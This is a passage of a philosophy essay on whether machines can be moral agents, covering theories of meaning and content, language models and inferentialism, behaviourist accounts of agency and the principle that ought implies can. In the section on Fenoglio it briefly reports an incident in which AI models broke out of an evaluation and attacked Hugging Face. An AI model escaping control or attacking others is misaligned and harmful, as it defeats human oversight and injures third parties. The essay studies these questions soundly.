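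Step 3 also has trouble with the principle that ought implies can, since nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. Normativists have tried saying that a speaker ought to apply the word *only if* the thing is green. But this implies only that she has no duty to call a red thing green, and doesn't forbid her to. Daniel Whiting therefore replaces "ought" with "may". Hattiangadi also objects that a speaker has no obligation to apply "green" correctly if neither she nor her audience cares whether she tells the truth. Whiting answers that misapplying the word would still violate a semantic obligation, though not a serious one.

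Hattiangadi's side of this exchange seems stronger. Norms about honesty and assertion can explain why we think people ought to speak truthfully, without appealing to the meaning of "green".

This does not answer Kripke's sceptic, however. Even if correctness is only a way of sorting, something has to make 125 the correct answer and 5 an incorrect one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a theory might include a principle that assigns plus to a speaker on the basis of her dispositions and leaves room for error. The sceptic will then ask why that principle is right, rather than another that assigns her quus on the same basis.

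Millikan answered Kripke in 1990 with the example of the male hoverfly. When a female passes, he turns to intercept her, and the angle of his turn depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. His ancestors' flights fit many rules, including one that prescribes a different turn at a speed no hoverfly has yet met. But Millikan holds that the hoverfly has his turning mechanism because conforming to one particular rule brought his ancestors to females, and that the extra clause in the rival rule played no part in this. Conforming to the first rule is therefore his biological purpose, even when a gust of wind stops him from doing so. She thinks people who learn "plus" similarly acquire purposes from evolved learning mechanisms.

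Her answer handles finite and faulty dispositions well, but it relies on the assumption that one rule explains the ancestors' success better than a rival rule that fits the same flights. A sceptic can question this too, but would then be questioning biological explanation in general, not just theories of meaning. Arithmetic is a harder case than courtship because our ancestors' success never depended on adding numbers too long to read.

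Allan Gibbard concedes more to the normativists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, his slogan in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) is that the concept of meaning is normative but the property is natural. He explains the concept in terms of planning. To think that one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it, so to say that the woman means plus is partly to plan what to answer if one were in her place. Her meaning plus may still consist in a fact about her brain and habits. Similarly, someone can plan to take the shortest road, and a map can describe that road without mentioning plans.

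If Gibbard is right, an engineer could build something with the natural property without adding norms separately. But plans also have content, so planning can't be the original source of content. Gibbard's account explains what people are doing when they ascribe meanings, but we would need another theory to answer the sceptic's question about the plans themselves.

### Brandom on keeping score

The stronger claim, that norms give thoughts their content, faces a regress. Suppose following a rule requires an intention to follow it. That intention has content, so if content comes from following rules, having it requires following another rule, which requires another intention, and so on without end.

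Robert Brandom tries to stop the regress in *Making It Explicit* (1994) by starting from what people do rather than from rules they have in mind. Suppose a woman at the pond shouts that a child is in the water. She commits herself to that claim and to others that follow from it, such as that someone is in the water. Her hearers also judge whether she is entitled to the claim. She is entitled to it if she saw the child, but if a hearer points out that it is dusk and that someone lost a large doll there this morning, she has to give a better reason or withdraw the claim. Brandom calls this tracking of one another's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping", and he thinks the content of her claim is its role in this practice.

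Dretske and Fodor began with a state's causal connection to things and hoped to explain reasoning from there, whereas Brandom begins with reasoning and explains what a claim represents by what follows from it and what would justify it. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things responds to them reliably, but on Brandom's account it hasn't made a claim, because it doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to call them coloured. The same is true of a rescue robot whose alarm only sets off a siren.

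Brandom says that people institute the norms of this practice by treating moves as correct or incorrect. But treating a move as correct can itself be a mistake, so he concludes that it is "norms all the way down". Gideon Rosen and Hattiangadi have asked whether this explains how a practice comes to have norms. Critics also doubt that his account leaves room for truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A whole village could agree that a pond is empty while a child drowns in it, and on any adequate theory of content they would all be wrong. Brandom intends his theory to secure such objectivity, but philosophers dispute whether it does.

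Other normativists avoid the regress by denying that a thinker must follow or accept the norms that give her thoughts content. A country's laws bind citizens who have never heard of them, and norms of thought might bind thinkers in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that normativism about mental content may be viable only in this form.

### Haugeland on caring about getting it right

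Haugeland looked for the source of original intentionality in the thinker's own commitment. His main example, in the essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), is chess. Suppose a player sees a rook move diagonally. If she is really playing chess, she can't ignore it. She looks again, considers whether the piece is a bishop, and asks whether somebody knocked the board. If nothing explains it, she has to give up the idea that this is chess. Haugeland thought that scientists respond in much the same way to a result that their theory rules out.

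On Haugeland's account, a thought is about an object because the thinker holds the thought to a standard, the object can show that the thought has failed it, and the thinker refuses to tolerate the failure. Her commitment is closer to a resolve that she has to keep up for herself, whereas commitments in Brandom's practice are obligations to the other participants. In an earlier essay, Haugeland complained about artificial intelligence that computers "don't give a damn".

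Suppose the robot's camera shows a child in the water but its heat sensor detects nothing warm there. Engineers could program the robot to look again from another angle, test both instruments and discard the faulty reading. A follower of Haugeland will say that the robot goes through these steps without caring whether it is right. They must then explain what caring adds. If caring consists in persistent checking and a readiness to give up basic assumptions when every check fails, a machine could in principle care. If caring has to be felt, the account depends on the disputed claim that original content requires consciousness.

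### What happens to the blocking argument

According to the blocking argument, a machine must have content before it can have any obligations. If Brandom or Haugeland is right, the capacity to be bound by norms comes before content or together with it. Anderson also reverses the usual order, but he puts moral status first rather than norms of thought.

Premise 4 would then be secure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, normativists have not yet fully made their case against a purely natural theory. They borrow from Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" and from G. E. Moore's attack on natural definitions of goodness, both of which are controversial. A partial reduction might also work, in which dispositions and some norm that is not itself about meaning together fix content.

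But the same views weaken premise 5. No chemical analysis of a banknote reveals what makes it money, yet people have created money for centuries without a theory of what money is. Parents don't need a theory of content to bring a child into the practice of giving reasons. They treat her babble as claims, correct it and ask her why. If a machine could enter the practice in a similar way, its makers wouldn't need a theory of content either.

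Premises 1 and 2 create a different problem for the normativist. If they applied to norms of meaning as well as to moral obligations, a being would be subject to a norm of meaning only if it could act on the norm, and it could act on the norm only if it grasped it. Grasping a norm requires a thought with content, and on the bolder view that thought would depend on further norms, which the being would have to grasp first, so no one could ever have begun to think. A normativist who wants to keep the blocking argument therefore has to say that some norms bind beings who have not yet grasped them, and explain why moral norms are different.

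### Why norms of meaning are not moral norms

There is a fair reason to treat norms of meaning and moral norms differently, because a person can follow one kind while breaking the other. Someone can use "child", "water" and "drowning" perfectly, draw every correct inference, and walk away from a child drowning in a pond without breaking any norm of meaning. Another bystander might misuse a word, calling out that the child is "floundering" when he means "foundering", and still do what he ought to do by pulling the child out.

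The two kinds of norm also differ in whether people can opt out of them. A chess player who dislikes the rule for bishops can stop playing. Similarly, Alan Millar says that anyone who uses "green" with its usual meaning commits herself to using it that way, but it doesn't follow that she ought to take part in that practice, and she may have good reason to withdraw. Nobody can escape the duty to save a drowning child by deciding not to take part in morality.

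So even if a robot were bound by norms of meaning, it would not follow that it ought to save anyone. It would have something a moral agent needs, because a being that can give reasons and withdraw claims can also discuss what it ought to do. But it might recognise reasons about what is true without recognising any about what matters.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe what more full membership of a political community might require. They borrow John Rawls's idea that a person has two abilities, which he called moral powers. One is the ability to understand what is fair and act on it, and the other is the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worth doing. They argue that neither requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't believe that current systems have either power, or that future ones will develop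 them unless someone designs them in.

The rule-following problem arises again when people try to give a machine moral rules. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (2021), Badea and Artus argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a clever machine can always find a reading of its instructions that we would reject. Their example is the flying wedge in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade the play, and nothing in the rules covered the skill and artistry it stifled, but the authorities outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull. Badea and Artus conclude that values outside a set of rules guide its use, and that writing those values down as more rules only produces more rules to interpret.

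Their examples concern a less radical problem than Kripke's quus. The players understood the rules of football, but the rules didn't capture the point of the game. Similarly, a robot told to pull every child out of the water might drag out a swimming class even though it understands "child" and "water" as we do. If Kripke's sceptic is right, the difficulty is much deeper, but it is no worse for robots than for people.

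### Language models in the game of giving reasons

Brandom's theory seems at first to make it easier for language models to have concepts. If content consists in what follows from what, text is full of it, and a system could learn it without eyes or feelings. Ryan Simonelli's 2026 paper offers an inferentialist account of understanding without sentience. The causal theorist's worry that a model has never met a horse matters less if having the concept of a horse is mainly knowing that horses are animals, can be ridden and don't lay eggs.

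On Brandom's "strong" inferentialism, a claim's content includes both its inferential links to other sentences and the circumstances in which one may properly make it, including what one sees. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that a model trained only on text fits a more extreme version of inferentialism that leaves out perception, while a model that also takes in images could fit Brandom's version.

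The theory also requires a player to undertake commitments and answer for them, as well as to master inferences. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments, pressed the model to restate it in morally loaded terms, and then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. One answer from one model shows little about models in general, but the exercise shows how to test Keshet's claim that a model can't treat its own statements as binding.

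One can reject normativism and still deny that language models' outputs have meaning. Hattiangadi, who denies that meaning prescribes anything, argued jointly with Anders Schoubye in 2025 that these outputs are literally meaningless, as Leighton reports in *Do LLMs Speak?*. Leighton concludes that whether a model says anything depends on which theory of meaning one applies.

The most developed case against the models from Brandom's side comes from Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*. He describes a conversation with a language model as a new kind of language game, Wittgenstein's term for a shared activity in which utterances count as moves. In this game only the human side carries the norms, in three respects:

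1. Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only human beings are accountable for what follows.
3. An output has standing only if people take it up.

Fenoglio argues that when a model states a falsehood, the reader can judge the statement wrong, but the model has not broken a commitment, because it never made one. Greater capability would not change this, he says, because making a commitment requires a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and in which you bear the loss if they withdraw your entitlement. In his view, no behaviour could prove that a system occupies such a position. He applies this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. The models escaped human control, he argues, but people had set the objective and the permissions and had to answer for the breach.

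It is hard to see why these conditions should hold regardless of what a machine is like. Only people are accountable under present institutions, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future ones could give machines a position in the practice. He rules out only that a machine could gain that position on its own. But a baby can't do that either. She becomes a speaker because adults treat her as one before she has earned it, and this wouldn't work if she lacked the capacity to respond. A position that others confer therefore still depends partly on the candidate's capacities, so evidence about them can't be as irrelevant as Fenoglio claims.

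His argument about sanctions is stronger. Users already challenge a model's claims, and developers retrain it when it does badly, which looks a little like holding it to account. But this would be more than repair only if something could count as a loss for the model and the model lasted long enough to bear it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a related point about persons, whose moral powers belong to them over a complete life. A conversation with a language model may end within minutes, and it isn't clear whether a promise made in it would bind the one running copy, every copy of the same network, or the company that runs them.

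## The view that outward behaviour is enough for moral agency

Dretske, Millikan and Brandom disagree about what gives a thought its content, but they agree that this needs explaining. Other philosophers think we can decide whether a machine is a moral agent without first settling that question. Some, following Daniel Dennett, hold that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. Others leave mental states out of the definition of moral agency, and still others accept that mental states matter but say that behaviour is our only guide to them.

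### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an engineer works out the rescue robot's next movement from the voltages in its circuits and the forces on its arms. From the design stance, she assumes the robot will work as its makers intended, so she doesn't need to trace the wires to predict that the alarm will start the motors. From the intentional stance, a bystander treats the robot as a rational agent. He asks what it ought to believe, given what its camera detects, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then he predicts it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Without knowing anything about motors, he can predict that it will go round a fallen tree to reach the child.

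In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. Gudmunsen quotes John Heil's example of a laptop whose printer has run out of paper. Its owner might explain the icon bouncing on the screen by saying that the laptop wants to print something, has found no paper and hopes she will notice. If Dennett is right, this explanation is as literally true of the laptop as it would be of a colleague.

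The intentional stance gives us reason to attribute beliefs to something only where it gives us predictions we couldn't easily get otherwise, so it doesn't give beliefs to everything. Dennett considers a lectern described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that without it.

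In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered critics who thought he had made beliefs into useful fictions. A pattern is real, he said, if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. His example is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots. A complete list needs 900 entries, but a short instruction to print ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, produces the whole picture. If nine dots are wrong, the instruction and a list of the nine exceptions are still much shorter than the complete list, so the pattern is still real. If half the dots are reversed at random, no pattern remains.

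Similarly, "it wants to get children out of the water" summarises thousands of movements over many rescues, with exceptions for the days when a wheel slipped. The pattern in those movements would exist even if nobody had noticed it, which helps Dennett answer a charge of circularity. The charge is that if the robot had beliefs only because someone interpreted it, we would have to explain the interpreter's beliefs first.

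Two interpreters might summarise the same behaviour differently. One says that the robot looks for children, so each floating doll it fetches is a mistake. The other says that it looks for child-shaped things, so fetching a doll is not a mistake. Dennett thinks that if their predictions are equally good, no deeper fact makes one of them right. On this view, there is no further fact about original intentionality once we have described the patterns, so the theory we lack according to premise 4 of the blocking argument would have nothing to explain.

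This doesn't give us a naturalised theory in the strict sense. The bystander has to judge what it would be rational for the robot to believe and do, and Dennett's definition of a pattern doesn't explain what makes a belief rational.

Someone who accepts Dennett's account could also say what it would take for the robot to grasp an obligation. The descriptions "it wants to get children out" and "it thinks it ought to get children out" usually predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ if the owner orders the robot to stay in its dock, or if it arrives too late. We might expect a robot that thought it ought to save the child to object to the order, or to try to make amends for being late. If the second description predicted such behaviour better over a long period, then on Dennett's account the robot would think it ought to get children out.

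### Agency at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a "mind-less morality" that doesn't require an agent to have mental states at all. Whether something is an agent depends on what they call a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to record. At a given level, an agent must meet three conditions:

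- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose a bystander records only where the robot goes and what happens in the pond, while an engineer also records the robot's radio signals and software.

| Condition | What the bystander records | What the engineer records |
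|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | A child falls in, and the robot heads for her | A camera signal starts the rescue routine |
| Autonomy | The robot leaves its dock with no prompting | A radio signal from the owner's office sends it out |
| Adaptability | After missing a swimmer in high wind, it aims further upwind | A fixed learning program corrects the aim after each miss |

At the bystander's level, the robot meets all three conditions. At the engineer's level, it clearly meets only the first, because a signal prompts each patrol and the learning program never changes. A scientist who described a person as cells obeying fixed chemical laws would find no adaptability either, so the problem isn't special to robots. Nobody can therefore say whether the robot is an agent until someone has chosen a level, and an owner facing a lawsuit would have an interest in that choice.

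For moral agency, Floridi and Sanders add a threshold defined on the recorded features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the observers record how long the robot holds a swimmer's face under water, and set the limit at five seconds. If the robot carries out 200 rescues within the limit, it is good. If a strap catches during the next rescue and the swimmer is under for nine seconds, the robot is classed as evil, the same as a robot that drowns every swimmer.

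This might be a sensible safety test, but it would be a crude way to judge character. The threshold also has to cover the right things. A robot that watches a child drown without helping would count as good if the observers recorded only harmful actions and not missed rescues. The moral judgement that children matter comes from whoever chooses the features and sets the limit, not from the robot, which only supplies the numbers.

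### The charge of redefinition

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and widen its definition. In their view, dogs and software can be accountable as sources of good and evil without having free will or being responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge the wider class of moral agents as the "cost" of their approach, which lets them discuss the harm that software, animals and organisations do without first settling whether they have minds.

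The charge seems correct about the blocking argument. That argument is about beings that have obligations and must answer for meeting them, and Floridi and Sanders explicitly separate moral agency from responsibility. The robot could therefore be a moral agent in their sense even if the argument's conclusion is true. Their disagreement with Johnson, who calls computers moral entities but not moral agents, is also partly about words, since she agrees that a computer worm can do moral harm without mental states.

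Calling a robot a source of evil doesn't settle whether its engineers are responsible for what it does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between human moral agents and computers. It also asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for its behaviour.

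Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, avoids the charge by arguing that responsibility itself requires only the right behaviour. The argument begins with P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are those who are fitting targets of praise, blame and resentment. Gogoshin then asks what these responses do. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep his promises next time, whether or not he cares about promises as such. The resentment did not make breaking the promise wrong, and presumably he already knew that it was wrong.

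On this account, blame trains people to behave well and has little direct effect on their reasons. A robot that reliably follows its community's moral rules therefore meets the standard we actually apply to one another. Gogoshin adds that a stricter standard would probably exclude many people now in the moral community. Acting for moral reasons belongs to a higher level of agency, moral autonomy, which Gogoshin doesn't consider a realistic goal for robots.

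If this is right, premise 2 of the blocking argument is false. The man who rescues a child only for the reward would be a responsible agent, and so would a robot that grasped nothing. But blame is more sensitive to reasons than Gogoshin allows. If the man who promised to help his friend move was in hospital that day, his friend would stop resenting him on learning this, although he still broke his promise. People also resent a deliberate shove more than an accidental one that hurts just as much. They have to infer other people's intentions from what they say and do, but they care about the intentions themselves. Gogoshin's account explains how blame changes behaviour better than it explains why people withdraw blame.

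### The argument from what can be known

A more general argument for relying on behaviour is that we can't observe another being's inner states. We still have to decide how to treat it and whether to blame it, so we must base those decisions on what we can observe. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses this difficulty, the problem of other minds, to reject internal states as a requirement for moral agency. Tollon concludes that a machine may one day be morally responsible for something no human is responsible for.

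Coeckelbergh argues that a court deciding whether a defendant acted freely can't look inside his mind at the moment of the crime, so it reconstructs the scene and judges him by how he appears. Coeckelbergh thinks we do the same outside court, with people and with pets, and he calls the agency and responsibility we ascribe on this basis "virtual". On his view, if a robot someday appears to be a free and rational agent, we will be justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever is going on inside it. In 2009 he thought existing robots did not appear that way, so people should blame their designers and users.

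He accepts that some reconstructions are more adequate than others, which is hard to explain if only appearance counts. A court that finds a hidden diary may change its verdict because the diary is better evidence of what the defendant intended. It then treats the defendant's earlier appearance as misleading, rather than as a different truth about him. Similarly, an actor who plays a murderer convincingly is not guilty of murder to any degree.

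Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, makes a more careful claim, which he calls ethical behaviourism. It concerns what people owe to robots, not the reverse. He says that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He argues that behaviour is sufficient evidence of inner states, and doesn't deny that they exist or that they are what ultimately matters. He also counts brain activity as behaviour because we can record it, and says that scientists learn which activity goes with pleasure only by asking people in scanners what they feel.

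This position allows that behaviour can be deceptive. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping. You have good reason to think he was faking, but your evidence is still his behaviour. If he limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have no grounds for disbelieving him. Danaher wants us to test robots the same way.

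Danaher then considers philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act like people but have no conscious experience. He argues that even if only conscious beings have moral status, we should treat a zombie as we treat anyone else, because we can only have a duty to do what we are able to do. Nobody can tell whether another being is conscious except by outward signs, so nobody can have a duty to treat others according to whether they are actually conscious.

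Here the principle limits those who judge, whereas in premise 1 of the blocking argument it limits the machine, which must be able to act on an obligation to have one. The two uses are independent. A referee has no duty to penalise a foul he could not have seen, but the foul still took place. Similarly, if we can't tell whether the rescue robot grasps anything, we may be justified in treating it as though it does, but that doesn't make it able to act on an obligation. Danaher can accept this, since he says his conclusion is only about ethics and implies nothing about what consciousness is.

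Applying his argument to moral agency also changes the consequences of a mistake. If we wrongly think that a robot can suffer, we may waste care on it, but we may fail to hold its makers to account if we wrongly think it can be morally responsible for a child's death.

### Evidence besides behaviour

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, denies that behaviour is the only evidence we have. He argues that we infer a mind as the best explanation of behaviour, rather than just matching one creature's behaviour to another's. His example is a robot animal that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit, wags its tail like a dog and spins like a cat. It isn't similar enough to any real animal for a comparison, but if a robot dog with the same processing abilities can feel pain, so can this robot.

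If we want the best explanation of a behaviour, facts beyond the behaviour itself become relevant. A real dog that screams when kicked probably feels pain, but a robot dog may scream because its designers made it simulate pain. Smids thinks this is a much better explanation when we know how they built the robot and that it has no nervous system. Likewise, the rescue robot might say "I went in because I ought to" because it grasped an obligation, or because an engineer recorded the sentence to play after every rescue. Inspecting the software would show whether there was a recording.

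Danaher answers that origins and materials shouldn't decide the matter. Evolution shaped human beings, and breeders design animals. If you learned that your spouse of twenty years was a silicon-based alien from the Andromeda galaxy, it would be cruel to stop treating them as someone who mattered. But Smids says we should use what we know about a robot's design when we ask what its behaviour is evidence of. He doesn't claim that a designed or silicon-based being could never have a mind. His view seems right, and the alien case doesn't count against it, because nobody built the spouse to imitate affection.

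Christian List makes a related point against Dennett. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes from *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says that being interpretable as an agent is "merely indicative" of agency. It is good evidence that something meets the conditions for being an agent, but it isn't what makes something an agent.

A 1981 thought experiment by Ned Block shows why the distinction matters. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation and looks up the next one. A rescue robot could in principle work the same way, with a table that gave the right motor command for every possible sequence of camera images. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the robot's behaviour perfectly, but the robot would only be looking things up. A defender of Dennett can say that no such table would fit in the universe, so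 any real robot that behaved this well would have to be doing something more sophisticated. That is a good reason to trust behaviour in practice, but it treats behaviour as a sign of what is going on inside, which is List's view.

List's conditions for responsibility, as Gogoshin summarises them, are that an entity can make normative judgements about its options and respond correctly to them, can get the information it needs for those judgements, and has enough control to choose. List thinks a company can meet the first condition through an ethics committee or compliance department, and that an artificial system might have something equivalent. The robot could have a component that assessed each plan and blocked the bad ones. But a judgement has content, so we would still need a reason to say that this component judged leaving the child to be *wrong*, rather than just giving that plan a low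 number.

### Whether intentional states are hidden

Gudmunsen argues that the appeal to our ignorance works better against requiring moral agents to be conscious than against requiring them to have intentional states. He discusses Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who behaves much like a responsible person. Everyone can explain Data's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, which gives him what Thomas Powers calls external intentionality. The dispute is about internal intentionality, meaning inner states that make those explanations work.

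Felt experience may be impossible to check from outside. But on most theories, an internal state has its content because of its history, its structure or what it is made of, and people can investigate all of these. To apply Dretske's or Shea's theory to the rescue robot, an engineer could examine its training records, change its inputs and trace which internal states control its arms. Theories that derive content from consciousness are the exception, as Gudmunsen notes, because they make content as hard to check as experience.

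He presents the behaviourist with a dilemma. If nobody could ever check for internal intentionality, distinguishing it from the external kind would be pointless. Moral agents would still need intentional states, but anything that behaved like Data would have them. If people can check for internal intentionality, ignorance is no reason to leave it out of the conditions for moral agency. Either way, he thinks, a behaviourist should accept an intentionality condition and understand it functionally.

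Gudmunsen's further reason for choosing a functional account is less persuasive. Suppose research showed that intentional states need a structure found only in living brains. People who had dismissed such states as irrelevant would struggle to explain why Data still counted as a moral agent, whereas people who had already defined them by function could reject the definition the research used. He admits that this is a precaution. It is a reason for someone who wants to count machines as moral agents to find the functional account useful, but it is not evidence that the account is true.

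His main point does undermine the claim that practice must rest on outward behaviour alone. A difficulty remains because there is no agreed theory of intentionality. Millikan and Neander could examine the same training records, have access to every fact either considers relevant, and still disagree about whether the robot's alarm represents a child in need of help or a child-shaped thing.

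## What "ought implies can" requires of a machine

According to premise 1 of the blocking argument, a being under an obligation must be able to act on it. This premise is appealing mostly because of the principle that "ought implies can", which many philosophers accept. But the rescue robot can pull the child out of the pond whatever its alarm represents, even if it represents nothing. If the principle requires only this kind of ability, it gives no reason to think that obligations require thoughts.

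### The principle and its contrapositive

Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, though Roman lawyers had an earlier maxim that there is no obligation to do the impossible. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, cite a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) in which Kant says that an "ought" applies to an action only if the action is possible under natural conditions. Scholars disagree about how Kant understood the principle. Gardner, in *Reasons and Abilities*, asks whether "can" covers what a person is able to do as things stand, what she could do if her will were not weak, or what is humanly possible even if she could never do it herself.

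In its basic form the principle makes the first of these claims, and the second is its contrapositive:

- If A ought to do X, then A can do X.
- If A cannot do X, then it is not the case that A ought to do X.

The two are logically equivalent, but people mostly use the contrapositive, as King, in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, points out. Suppose Avery says that Taylor should help his mother recover from surgery. Zelda replies that he has no such duty, because he was in the accident too and can't get out of bed. The blocking argument has the same form: the robot cannot act on an obligation, so it has none. (Danaher used the principle to limit what people could owe to robots, not what robots could owe to people.)

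Some philosophers hold the weaker view that "ought" only takes "can" for granted, as "my cat is on the mat" takes for granted that the speaker has a cat. King objects that someone who says "my cat isn't on the mat" still takes the cat for granted, whereas Zelda's reason for denying that Taylor ought to help is that he can't.

### Vranas's argument

Vranas (2007) begins the most thorough defence of the principle, *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, by defining its terms. An agent "ought" to do something if the facts of the situation, known or unknown, give her an obligation to do it, even if other obligations outweigh it. She "can" do it if she has both the opportunity and the ability, which includes skills, physical capacities and know-how. The obligation and the ability must exist at the same time, so a traveller who is obliged in the morning to keep an evening appointment may no longer be obliged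 after she misses her flight at noon.

His argument has three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is one of her potential actions.
3. If doing something is one of an agent's potential actions, she can do it.

Therefore an agent who has an obligation to do something can do it.

The last premise is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential action" to mean an action the agent can perform. Lifting a truck with his bare hands, for example, isn't a potential action of his. The first premise is also fairly safe, since it would be strange for a moral obligation to give nobody any moral reason to act. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Vranas finds almost tautological. He argues that reasons for belief concern potential beliefs, so reasons for action should concern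 potential actions.

A critic can reply that the second premise, once we replace "potential action" with its definition, means that reasons imply ability, and that anyone who doubts that obligations imply ability will doubt this too. Vranas supports the premise by attacking its rivals. On one rival theory, people have a reason to do whatever it would be good for them to do. A mother would then have a reason to run faster than light if that would save her baby from a train, and a man under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. These results count against that theory, but a critic could reject it and still hold that people sometimes have reasons to do things they can't do.

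### Broken promises, debts and dilemmas

Much of the case against the principle consists of examples. A student who promised a paper by 9 am went to the cinema the night before and has written nothing by 8:57. A man due to marry in Boston at 9 am boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. A debtor loses her money to a thief ten minutes before her loan is due. The student, the groom and the debtor all seem to remain obligated until the deadline, although none of them can meet it.

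Vranas answers that an obligation ends when the inability begins, and that a new one usually replaces it. For example, the debtor has to repay the bank as soon as she can, and the bridegroom has to apologise. Both sides agree that at 9:01 nobody is obligated to hand in a paper by 9:00, so they disagree only about when the obligation ends.

One of his arguments for the earlier time involves a rare book. A woman has promised to return a friend's copy by 9 am, but she left it in a distant country. At 8:30 she can buy the only other copy, which would please her friend just as much. She clearly ought to buy it and hand it over. If her original obligation lasted until 9 am, she would now have to deliver both copies, and nobody thinks she does.

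The principle may still seem to let people off too easily, since the bridegroom escaped his obligation by breaking it. Vranas replies that we can blame him for boarding the plane, because at 8:30 he still had an obligation not to do anything that would make him miss the wedding. We would blame him even if the bride called the wedding off a minute later. The student likewise deserves to fail the course.

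Bassford would instead change the principle to "ought implies can or could have". The student could have written the paper, so this version allows that she still ought to hand it in.

In a moral dilemma, someone seems to have two obligations that she can't fulfil together. A lifeguard sees two swimmers drowning far apart and can reach only one. If she ought to save each, and it follows that she ought to save both, then she ought to do something impossible. Vranas says that what she ought to do, all things considered, depends on all her moral reasons together, and that reasons combine the way numbers add up. A set of numbers has only one sum, so she can't have two separate obligations of this kind. He admits that this defence is very sketchy. It also assumes that reasons combine like numbers, which people who believe in real dilemmas are likely to deny.

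Addicts present a different difficulty, because they seem to have obligations that they can't help breaking. Vranas points out that smokers refrain from smoking on planes and kleptomaniacs rarely steal in front of the police, so their impulses are very hard to resist but not irresistible. He then imagines a pyromaniac who reacts uncontrollably to a certain perfume and starts setting fires at random. He compares her to a malfunctioning robot and says that the concept of obligation doesn't apply to her during these fits. She lacks control over what she does at those moments, whereas a rescue robot in good working order might have it.

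### Further objections and the experiments

Julia Driver pointed out in 1983 that three plausible claims conflict. The claims are that whoever promises to do something has an obligation to do it, that people have obligations to do only what they can do, and that people sometimes make promises they can't keep. A defender of "ought implies can" has to say that a promise to do the impossible creates some other obligation, such as a duty to warn the person relying on it.

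Apologies raise a similar problem. A careful driver whose car skids on ice and injures a pedestrian will apologise, but if she couldn't have stopped the car, it's unclear what she has to apologise for. Vranas thinks that in such cases "I am sorry" expresses regret without admitting wrongdoing. This seems right about many accidents, though some such drivers would insist they mean more than regret.

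Michael Stocker described a man who is about to clear broken glass from a path when barefoot children tie him to a tree. He can fairly protest that they are keeping him from something he ought to do. But if "ought" implies "can", his obligation ended when they tied him up. Obligations that come with roles also seem to hold when people cannot meet them. Richard Feldman says that teachers ought to explain things clearly, and that incompetent teachers may be unable to do so.

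Other critics say that the principle demeans disabled people. If having obligations is part of being a moral agent, and a disability removes some obligations, then a disabled person seems to be less of a moral agent. But a man who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, and he is as much a moral agent as the lifeguard is, because he can still recognise duties and act on them. The blocking argument is about whether something can have duties at all, which is a different question from whether it can perform a particular act.

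Experiments suggest that many people don't accept that "ought" implies "can". In 2015 Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri reported eight experiments in which participants read short stories about people who were unable to do something and judged whether those people had a moral obligation to do it. Participants often said the obligation held, whatever the kind of inability and however long it lasted. But their judgments of blame depended heavily on ability. In 2016 Vladimir Chituc and colleagues reported three experiments on cases such as a broken promise to meet a friend. Most participants said a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, but only if the inability was his own fault.

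These results undermine the claim that the principle is simply common sense. They don't show that it is false, because people can miss a conceptual link between concepts they use every day, and because participants may not have used "ought" to mean that the person had an obligation. Some may have meant that keeping the promise would have been best, and others that the man was to blame. The blame reading fits well with the finding that fault makes a difference.

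### The "ought" of deliberation and the "ought" of ideals

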